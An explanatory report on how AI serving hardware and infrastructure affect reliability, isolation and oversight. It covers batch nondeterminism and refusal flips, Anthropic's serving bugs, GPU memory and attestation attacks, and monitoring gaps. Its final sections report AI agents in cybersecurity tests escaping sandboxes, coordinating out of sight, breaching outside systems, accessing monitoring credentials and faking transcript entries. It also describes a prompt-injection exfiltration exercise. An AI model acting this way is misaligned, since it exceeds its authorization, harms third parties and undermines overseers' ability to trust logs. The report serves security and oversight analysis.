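A graphics chip (GPU) has many cores that work at the same time. Much of a model's work is long sums, and in a large batch each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, that would leave cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the subtotals. In the BF16 example, a single core that starts with 1 and adds the small numbers in turn gets 1, but if the first core holds the 1 while a second adds up the small numbers, the total is 1.008. Real chips often keep running totals at higher precision, which shrinks these differences but doesn't remove them.

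The number of other people using a service can therefore affect an answer in five steps:

1. Traffic determines how many requests the server puts in a batch.
2. The size of the batch determines how the software splits each sum.
3. Different splits round differently, which slightly changes the probability of each possible next token.
4. If two tokens are nearly tied, the change can put the other one ahead.
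5. The model continues from a different token, so the rest of the answer can diverge.

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even without random sampling. Chat products usually pick each token partly at random from the likely candidates, but developers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

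Yuan and colleagues report a pair of runs in which the leading token changed from "know" to "have". The first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, the two were nearly tied, with "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that most rounding differences have no effect, because the leading token is usually too far ahead.

A model's answers to the same request can vary because the size of a batch affects every request in it, and users can't control how many other requests arrive with theirs. No text leaks from one user's request into another's. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would repeat its answers. People often attribute this variation to GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab considers that explanation incomplete, and quotes a sentence from Yuan and colleagues' paper as an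 example of it. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

A developer who sends safety test prompts one at a time to an otherwise idle server may get the same refusals on every run and conclude that the model's behaviour is fixed. In production, the server processes the same prompts in batches of many sizes, which the test hasn't covered.

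### How much do the chip and its settings matter?

Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7–8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, with random sampling off. They ran each model in all twelve combinations of chip type (NVIDIA L40S or A100), number of chips (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

In BF16, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave answers that diverged between setups on over 90% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test. In the 32-bit format, only 2.2% diverged. In reasoning models, the two leading tokens often have almost the same probability, and the long chains of thought these models write before they answer create more chances for such near-ties.

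The paper's best-known number, "up to 9% variation in accuracy", is a standard deviation across the twelve setups for the most affected model, on a competition with only 30 questions. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the deviation amounts to fewer than three questions. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. Most of its answers changed somewhere, but the changes rarely altered its overall score by much.

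The probabilities varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S, and more on four chips than on two. They also varied more in small batches than in large ones. Yuan and colleagues did not test models above 70 billion parameters. They measured accuracy rather than refusals, so their results show that a change of chip can alter an answer, but not how often it turns a refusal into compliance.

More precise arithmetic removes most of the variation, including variation between chips. Doing everything in 32 bits takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, which is too expensive for many services. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

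### Making the arithmetic independent of the batch

A kernel here is a small program that does one type of calculation on a chip. Thinking Machines Lab calls a kernel batch-invariant if it adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The simplest way to achieve this is to always split the work the same way, even when another way would be faster.

The hardest case is attention, the calculation that relates each token to the earlier ones. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 values into four parts of 250 to keep four cores busy, and into a different number of parts at another time. The batch-invariant version fixes the part size at 256, so it divides the same 1,000 values into three parts of 256 and one of 232 regardless of traffic.

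With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. A smaller Qwen model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests, although Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into optimising the new version.

Serving programs that have since adopted the idea include SGLang and vLLM, an open-source program that many operators use. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's deterministic mode. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its version is still in beta and operators have to switch it on. It originally required NVIDIA's newer H- or B-series chips, but now supports older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel. The documentation lists the models on which the developers have checked it and warns of one remaining gap, which can appear when a model with unusual dimensions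 runs across several chips.

Whether the fix works has also depended on the chip. In *Batch-invariance*, a student report, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried the first version of vLLM's fix on two consumer graphics cards and found that none of the models they tested was batch-invariant. In the worst case, 1,000 identical requests to a small Qwen model produced 632 different answers. They did not test the model on which the fix's developer had reported success, and vLLM has since changed the code. Separately, a software engineer (monishver11) reported in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* that, with the fix turned on, one of vLLM's automated tests sometimes failed on NVIDIA's L4 chips but passed on other hardware.

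Batch-invariant kernels make a model's answers repeatable only on the same hardware and software. If a lab tests a model on one type of chip and serves it on another, the calculations will still differ slightly. Repeatable answers aren't necessarily safe either, since a model that complies with a harmful request will then comply every time. But testers will see the same answer that users get, as long as the setup, prompt and other settings match.

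### Do refusals change with the batch?

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, combined four studies that compared a model's answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions, with random sampling off. Some prompts tested safety, using harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions designed to expose bias. Others tested capability (knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness). If batching only reworded answers at random, answers to both kinds of prompt should change about equally often.

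The first study tested batches of up to 32 requests on three models of 1–3 billion parameters and scored 31,410 answers. Changing the batch size changed the automatic scorer's label for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of capability prompts, which suggested that batching affected refusals more than other behaviour. A smaller repeat used prompts whose answers seemed more likely to change. It found higher rates, 1.68% and 0.42%, in a similar ratio.

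Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. The other 46 were mistakes by the scorer, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The correction lowered the rate to about 0.16%, or roughly one answer in 600. That is close to the uncorrected rate for capability prompts, so much of the original gap may have come from the scoring. Kadadekar was the only reviewer, and a second might have judged some of the changes differently.

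An extension to 15 models, with 127,224 records, found that safety answers didn't generally change more often than capability answers. They changed 0.94 times as often. The share of prompts whose safety labels changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training didn't detectably explain the differences. Batching didn't generally make the models less safe, since 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way.

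These counts came from software that searched for patterns in the text, without the manual check that removed most of the apparent changes in the first study, so the true rates could be lower. The extension also found that models whose wording changed more often had more refusal flips, with a correlation of 0.909. Part of this correlation is expected, because a refusal can't flip unless the text changes. The correlation is still useful because counting changed answers takes much less work than judging whether each one is safe.

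**Other people's requests.** Kadadekar also tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch affects a model's answer. The study compared five mixtures of requests in batches of eight, with 14,250 records, and found no overall effect. This rules out a large effect. But the study could reliably detect only changes of 4.7 percentage points or more, about twice the highest flip rate of any of the 15 models, so it could have missed a small one.

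Two details make the result less reassuring. Of the 31 refusal flips, 28 were in the unsafe direction, far more than chance would normally produce. Second, Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. If many of them ran separately, the study would tend to miss an effect. Thirty-one flips are too few to justify redesigning a service to control which requests share a chip, but they are a good reason to repeat the study with better confirmation that requests share a batch.

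The last study used an NVIDIA H100 chip to rerun 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first study. With vLLM's ordinary kernels, 22 labels flipped and 25 answers changed in some way. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels or answers changed. This is strong evidence that the order of calculation caused those flips, because the model, prompts and chip stayed the same. The 22 in 55 isn't an estimate of how often refusals flip, since Kadadekar chose prompts whose labels had already changed. The test also covered only the three small models and one version of vLLM.

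All four studies are by one independent researcher, and none tested large commercial models. Their results suggest that changing the batch can flip a refusal but rarely does so in small models. In related studies, Kadadekar found that compression had a much larger effect, and recommends testing compression first, then testing refusals at the batch setting the service uses.

When a product picks tokens partly at random, the model can already refuse a borderline request once and comply the next time, so batching probably adds little risk. Batching matters more when someone treats a single test at temperature zero as proof of what the model will always do.

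### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Small rounding differences are normal in software that works as intended, but bugs in the serving stack can do much more damage. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three such bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. The three bugs overlapped in time but affected different models and services.

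| Bug | Dates in 2025 | Models | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 18 September, when the last fix was in place | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own, Bedrock and Vertex AI |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted answers | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own only |
| Compiler fault on TPUs | 25–26 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's own only |

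The routing bug at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, which would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers caused more requests to go to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The share depended heavily on where customers had bought access to the model. It peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

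Individual users could fare much worse than these percentages suggest, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message misrouted.

The wrong setting on TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious error. Anyone who read the answer could at least see these symptoms.

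### The compiler fault

The third bug was harder to find because it depended on batch size. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Claude's software ranks tokens by probability across many chips, discards the least likely ones, and then picks one of the rest at random.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. It later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two operations could then give different results for which token was the most probable, which could remove the most probable token from the candidates.

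On 26 August 2025, Anthropic released code that corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround. Its engineers didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a faster, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. Any errors from this method should have affected only very unlikely tokens, but on TPUs it sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations.

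The same code worked correctly on an ordinary processor. On a TPU, the fault could appear or disappear depending on which calculations ran before it and whether the engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic worked with the compiler's developers on a fix and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It also moved more of the calculation to 32 bits and accepted a small loss of efficiency. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, from October 2025, reports a different bug in choosing tokens, in which a subtle error in code that restricts the choice produced sequences unlike those the model normally handles.

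### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran capability benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also checked some answers by hand and released the change to a small group first. These checks missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change a benchmark score. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, in which a small real decline looks like ordinary variation.

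User reports were confusing too, because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

A customer who had tested Sonnet 4 in July had no reliable way to know that some requests were later running under different conditions until Anthropic explained the problem. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing bug began, the company's status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), described two of the faults and the models they affected.

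Anthropic's postmortem reports degraded quality but gives no refusal rates for the affected requests, so it doesn't establish whether safety declined. Safety evaluations detected no problem, perhaps because refusals were unaffected, but the evaluations may also have been too insensitive or may not have run on the affected servers. A fault that removes the most probable token could in principle disrupt the start of a refusal, since the first few tokens strongly affect whether a model refuses. It could also turn a compliant answer into a refusal. There is no public evidence of how often either happened.

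Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. This is compatible with the experiments on batch size. Rounding can vary with traffic, as it does on nearly all hosted services, even when the operator doesn't switch to a cheaper model or deliberately save on computation.

After the incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, which could catch a routing error that a test on a separate machine would miss.

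Quality problems returned in March and April 2026, but this time the serving stack was working normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three product changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning from a session, and an instruction to write shorter answers. Internal use and evaluations again did not reproduce the problems at first. As in 2025, the changes affected different groups of users at different times, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. A customer who saw only worse answers could not tell whether the cause was a chip, a misrouted request or a new default setting.

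## Which isolation guarantees depend on the hardware?

Cloud companies often rent one machine, and sometimes one graphics chip, to several customers at once. Each customer expects that the others can't read its prompts and answers or alter its model. Software keeps the customers apart, but only if no program can read data that an earlier one left on the chip, and stored numbers don't change unexpectedly. Researchers have found chips that don't meet these conditions.

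### LeftoverLocals: data left on the chip

GPU programs keep the numbers they are working on in a small, fast area called local memory. To keep one tenant's data private from another, something must clear this area, or block access to it, before another program runs. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reported that this protection was missing on some chips, so an attacker could read leftover data just by running an ordinary GPU program on the same machine.

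The security firm tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak on chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google confirmed it on some chips from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and tests on Intel hardware showed no leak. Earlier academic studies had found leaks on NVIDIA's chips, which may have led the company to fix them.

On one large AMD card, about 5.5 MB leaked each time a program used the GPU, or 181 MB for each question to a 7-billion-parameter model. That was enough to reconstruct the model's answer with only a few wrong, missing or repeated words, and a victim would have had almost no way to notice. Trail of Bits had replaced one calculation routine in the chat program with a more typical one, so the experiment shows what the chip allowed rather than what the original program leaked.

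Apple fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked when Trail of Bits retested it that January. Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes for their chips, though Qualcomm's covered only some devices. According to SecurityWeek, AMD planned a fix for March 2024 that would be off by default, so owners would be protected only if they turned it on.

### GPUHammer: a single bit that ruins a model

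Repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells can flip bits stored in the rows beside it. Engineers have known about this fault, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory since 2014. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to produce it in the memory of a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000. They assumed that attacker and victim take turns on the same card, with error correction off.

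They found only eight bit flips, but a single flip could cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models to below 1%. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%. A 16-bit weight stores its size partly as a power of two, and flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies or divides the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, a far larger error than compression or batching causes.

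Two other NVIDIA cards, the RTX 3080 and the A100, showed no bit flips. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the card can detect and correct flipped bits. ECC can slow a model on the A6000 by up to 10% and takes 6.25% of the card's memory. Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn ECC off.

ECC stopped every published attack of this kind until August 2026, when *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) showed that it was not enough on the A6000. With ECC off, its attack produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on that card, compared with 16 in the 2025 study. At that rate, several flips sometimes land in the same 16-byte block, which is more than the card's ECC can repair.

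| Flipped bits in one block | What ECC does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Repairs the block | The program continues normally |
| Two | Detects the damage but can't repair it | Every program on the card stops until someone resets it |
| Three or more | May "repair" the block to a wrong value | The program can continue with wrong data and no warning |

With ECC on, the attack caused roughly one unrepairable error an hour. If each error required a 20-minute reset, as it can in a cloud, the machine would be out of service for more than five hours a day. On a machine with a single tenant, Lin and colleagues also turned an ordinary program's access to the card into full control of the host computer. Even a firm that doesn't share its cards may run downloaded models or an agent's code on them, as The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* points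 out.

NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for researchers, reports NVIDIA's guidance that neither ECC alone nor a driver update fully fixes the problem. NVIDIA expects a properly configured IOMMU to "block or substantially limit" the takeover. The experiments support "limit" better than "block", because one of the errors that Lin and colleagues found on the A6000 with ECC on worked even with the IOMMU on. Another 26 could lead to a takeover only if the IOMMU was off.

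Three other workstation cards with the same type of memory, GDDR6, also had bit flips. No flips appeared in tests of newer GDDR6 cards or of cards with HBM, the memory in data-centre chips such as the A100 and H100. The largest AI services run mostly on such chips, so this attack probably doesn't affect them in its present form.

Neither study tested refusals. The 2026 paper cites *PrisonBreak*, by Coalson and colleagues, which describes jailbreaking language models with at most 25 targeted bit flips. Flipping those particular bits would be much harder than ruining a model with one large error. But a model that had lost only its refusals would be harder to spot than one that had stopped working.

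### What attestation proves

Even if the chip separates tenants perfectly, the cloud company's software can normally read everything on the machine. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, never receives. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX, and NVIDIA offers a counterpart for GPUs.

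A customer can't see from outside whether this protection is on, so the processor supplies signed evidence, called attestation. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how it works on AMD's chips:

1. As the virtual machine starts, a separate security processor on the chip computes a measurement, which is a digital fingerprint of the machine's initial contents.
2. The security processor puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a key that comes from values set in the chip during manufacture.
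3. The customer checks the signature against AMD's certificates, to confirm that the report came from a genuine AMD chip.
4. The customer compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the software they expected, checks the reported settings, and only then sends any data.

Asad and colleagues describe the measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the software contains a back door, the report gives the fingerprint of that software, and a customer who expected that fingerprint will accept it. Similarly, attestation can't show that a model refuses dangerous requests. At most, it can show that the machine started with the same model and serving software that someone tested earlier, and only if the measurement covers the model. If the virtual machine downloads the model's weights after it starts, the measurement can't confirm which weights the machine loaded unless the measured software checks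 them.

The report also doesn't show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker could divert a connection from the server the customer had checked to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

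### TEE.fail: an attacker in the server room

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed an attack that assumes the attacker controls the server's operating system and can attach a device to its memory. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building it for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts.

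Researchers extracted a signing key from an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign false attestation reports for software running without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language-model application unprotected, and took secret keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server chips. A customer who followed every step of the attestation process would have seen a valid signature and the expected measurement.

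Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also indicated to the researchers that an update could not change the memory encryption on existing processors.

In September 2026, a second team, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, made the attack cheaper and more powerful. Their paper, *DDRop*, describes a device built from $159 of parts that an intruder could install in minutes. On Intel's TDX, they made their own virtual machine report a trusted one's measurement. They could also read another customer's protected memory, though according to The Hacker News they showed this only in TDX's default mode. Intel's optional stricter mode does not prevent the forged measurement.

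### Should physical attacks count?

The chip makers' position depends on separating a cloud company's two usual roles, running the hypervisor and looking after the hardware. As Asad and colleagues explain, SEV-SNP treats the company as hostile in the first role but trusted in the second. This still protects against many dangers, such as a hacked hypervisor or an employee with remote access. Physical attacks require access to a running machine, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues is much harder to get in a tightly guarded data centre. A provider caught tampering with its own servers would also lose its reputation.

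Stronger protection can also mean less protected memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier design for personal computers had better memory encryption than the server version but supported only 512 MB, while the server version supports a terabyte. Even a small language model needs several gigabytes, so the older design would have been too small for this purpose.

Critics reply that customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the provider. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these systems are supposed to address. De Meulemeester and colleagues list realistic ways to get it: a technician with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, or a government order. Customers can't inspect the building, and ordinary attestation reports don't show who has been inside it. Some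 blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid report, so the attacker may own the building where the machine is kept.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable engineering, but it contradicts any unqualified promise to protect data "even from the cloud provider". A bank that rents from a large, audited provider can accept the exclusion and still gain a lot, because far fewer people can read its data. Someone who chose confidential computing because they distrust the host gains much less, since the guarantee assumes that the host won't physically tamper with the servers.

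Proof of a server's location would partly solve this problem. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes matching the processor's report with a second one from a security chip that the cloud provider has certified, which would show that the machine is in the provider's data centre. Customers would still need to trust the provider's guards and technicians, but they could reject servers located elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting this kind of check.

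Some attacks use only software and need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor could read and change protected memory on AMD's system, or forge valid reports. Another such attack, *SKYFALL*, extracts data from protected virtual machines, and AMD gave it an official vulnerability number. These attacks break a promise that AMD makes, so they are ordinary bugs that a customer can reasonably expect AMD to address.

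### The chip, the setting and the building

These cases differ in what a customer has to find out before relying on a guarantee.

| The guarantee depends on | Example | How to check | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip model | Whether programs can read leftover local memory | Ask for the exact model and memory type, and look for published tests | The provider moves the work to another card |
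| A setting | Whether ECC and the IOMMU are on | Read the setting on the machine, or ask the provider for evidence | An administrator or tenant turns it off to gain speed or memory |
| Who controls the building | Whether an attestation report is genuine | Rely on contracts, inspections or proof of location | The provider uses another company's data centre, or an insider tampers with a server |

A guarantee can depend on both settings and hardware. ECC is a setting on the A6000, but the H100 also has error correction built into its memory. Even with ECC on, a card's protection depends on how well its memory resists multiple bit flips. OSG therefore advises its members to list their GPU models and memory types as well as check their settings.

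Tenants may not be able to change a setting even when they know it matters. Three of the four vulnerable cards in the 2026 study were rented, and the provider gave Lin and colleagues no option to turn ECC on. A firm in that position can choose another provider or another card, or avoid putting anything on the machine that it can't risk losing.

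## When do monitors see less than their operators believe?

Confidential computing deliberately keeps a cloud company from reading its customers' data, but other boundaries can unintentionally hide an agent's actions from the people responsible for it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

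A monitor that is switched on can still miss activity, report it only after the harm has occurred, or produce logs that nobody reads. Monitoring more places addresses missing data, but storing more logs doesn't help if nobody reads them.

### A virtual machine that keeps security software out

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software (EDR) on every laptop. It records which programs start, which files they change and where they connect, and it alerts the security team to suspicious patterns. When corporate security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why their EDR couldn't see inside it. Anthropic explained that the virtual machine that confines Claude's code also keeps the EDR out. To the EDR on the laptop, the whole virtual machine looks like one opaque program.

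A company could have EDR running on every laptop and still have no EDR record of the commands an agent runs in Cowork, even though a check would show that the EDR is installed and healthy.

Anthropic's remedy so far is to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards. If an agent damages a shared folder at ten o'clock and the security team collects the log at eleven, the team can find out what happened but is too late to prevent the damage. The logs also come from the product itself, so they are a weaker check than separate security software would be.

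Anthropic has since moved some parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine. It moved the agent's local MCP servers partly because they were hard to audit inside it. They now run like any other software on the laptop, where EDR should be able to observe them, but the virtual machine no longer contains them. The agent's commands still run inside the virtual machine, which contains them but also hides them from the EDR.

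A security team may see much more of what Claude Code does on the same laptop. The programs it sandboxes run directly on the laptop's operating system, so EDR can generally observe them. On Windows, however, the sandbox needs WSL2, which is a virtual machine. A company that moves its developers to WSL2 to get the sandbox should check whether its EDR covers programs there.

### Records that look normal

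A complete log can still fail to reveal an attack. Anthropic warns that if hidden instructions in a web page or file lead an agent to send out private data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. That may be slightly too strong, since an investigator who also had the text the agent read could connect the request to the instructions, but an ordinary event log may not include that text. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, even though this adds delay.

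Live inspection can also miss harmful actions when the user supplies the malicious instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine setup work. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic's model-level defences check for actions that depart from what the user wants, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the attack.

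What a monitor can detect also depends on where it runs. Requests from Cowork look the same to Anthropic's servers as requests from any other customer's program. So to block uploads made with an attacker's credentials, Anthropic had to put the check inside the virtual machine, the only place where software could tell which requests belonged to the user's session. A trace can also be missing calls, as LangChain's can when callbacks aren't passed along to asynchronous work.

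### The same model through different suppliers

A model's maker can monitor only the traffic it receives, and that depends on how the customer gets the model. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider agrees not to keep prompts and answers after processing them, usually with some exceptions. Under modified abuse monitoring, which Microsoft offers to approved Azure customers with sensitive data, Microsoft doesn't store prompts and answers for its staff to review. With open weights, the customer downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, so the maker doesn't receive the traffic.

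| How the customer gets the model | Who can check requests as they arrive | Who can normally read them later |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's service, ordinary terms | The maker | The maker, until it deletes them, and the customer if it keeps a log |
| The maker's service, zero data retention | The maker | The customer, if it keeps a log |
| A cloud partner that runs the model itself | The cloud company | Depends on the cloud company's terms and the customer's settings |
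| Azure with modified abuse monitoring | Microsoft, with automated filters | The customer, if it keeps a log |
| Open weights on private machines | The customer | The customer, if it keeps a log |

Customers often have to turn on logging themselves. As of 2025, Amazon Bedrock's log of prompts and answers was off by default. Claude Code exported usage data to a company's monitoring system only if someone turned the export on, and the export left out the text of prompts unless the company changed another setting. Providers change these defaults, so customers need to check the current ones.

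These defaults can leave a gap in monitoring that no party notices. Suppose a firm builds a product on a model it gets through the maker's service, then moves to a cloud partner to keep its data in one country. The model's name and answers stay the same, so the firm may assume the maker still watches for misuse. If the cloud partner neither keeps the text nor sends it to the maker, and the firm never turned on its own log, nobody can read the conversation after an incident.

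Keeping less text also protects people, because a provider can't leak records it doesn't have. A hospital, for example, has good reason to stop outsiders from storing its patients' details. Under zero data retention, automated filters can still block a single dangerous request, but misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests is harder to detect because the provider no longer has the earlier requests that would reveal the pattern. Privacy limits can also slow ordinary repairs, as they did when Anthropic investigated its serving bugs in 2025.

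When a customer chooses zero data retention, someone else has to take over the monitoring that the provider gives up. A large hospital may have a security team that can do it, but a small firm that chose the option because it sounded safer may have nobody.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in 2026

Laboratories' test environments can have similar gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had turned off some of its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

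According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test relied on isolation. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend agents on separate tasks to communicate. But the sandboxes could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Agents used it to communicate with each other and to get online.

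Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

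OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
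| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving the package service's credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

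The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

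OpenAI already had programs that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes while working, and look for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these programs covered many of its advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident, where they might have helped. The agents in those evaluations were practising cyberattacks with their safeguards off, so the claim "We monitor our agents' reasoning" would have been false for them, even though it was true for most of OpenAI's coding agents.

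OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since some agents wrote openly that they were attacking outside systems. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve the monitor's detection of this type of behaviour. A monitor will usually do better on an incident its developers already understand than on a new one. The outside investigation doesn't settle whether the estimate is right, because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside its scope (Greenblatt, 2026).

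The incident also put the monitoring at risk. According to Axios, the agents could read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked some recorded tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The fakes were small tests, and the investigators saw no successful changes to the original transcripts during the period they studied. Still, some of these agents were trying to alter their transcripts, and anyone who relies on a transcript assumes that the agent it describes couldn't do so.

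### Tests that Anthropic believed were offline

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a simpler failure of isolation. In four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

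Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude might have got online. It used AI agents for the search so that it could report any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that also came from tests with internet access, and Anthropic noticed this in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The missed set contained the fourth case, which dated from January, so the evidence had existed for about seven months before Anthropic recognised it.

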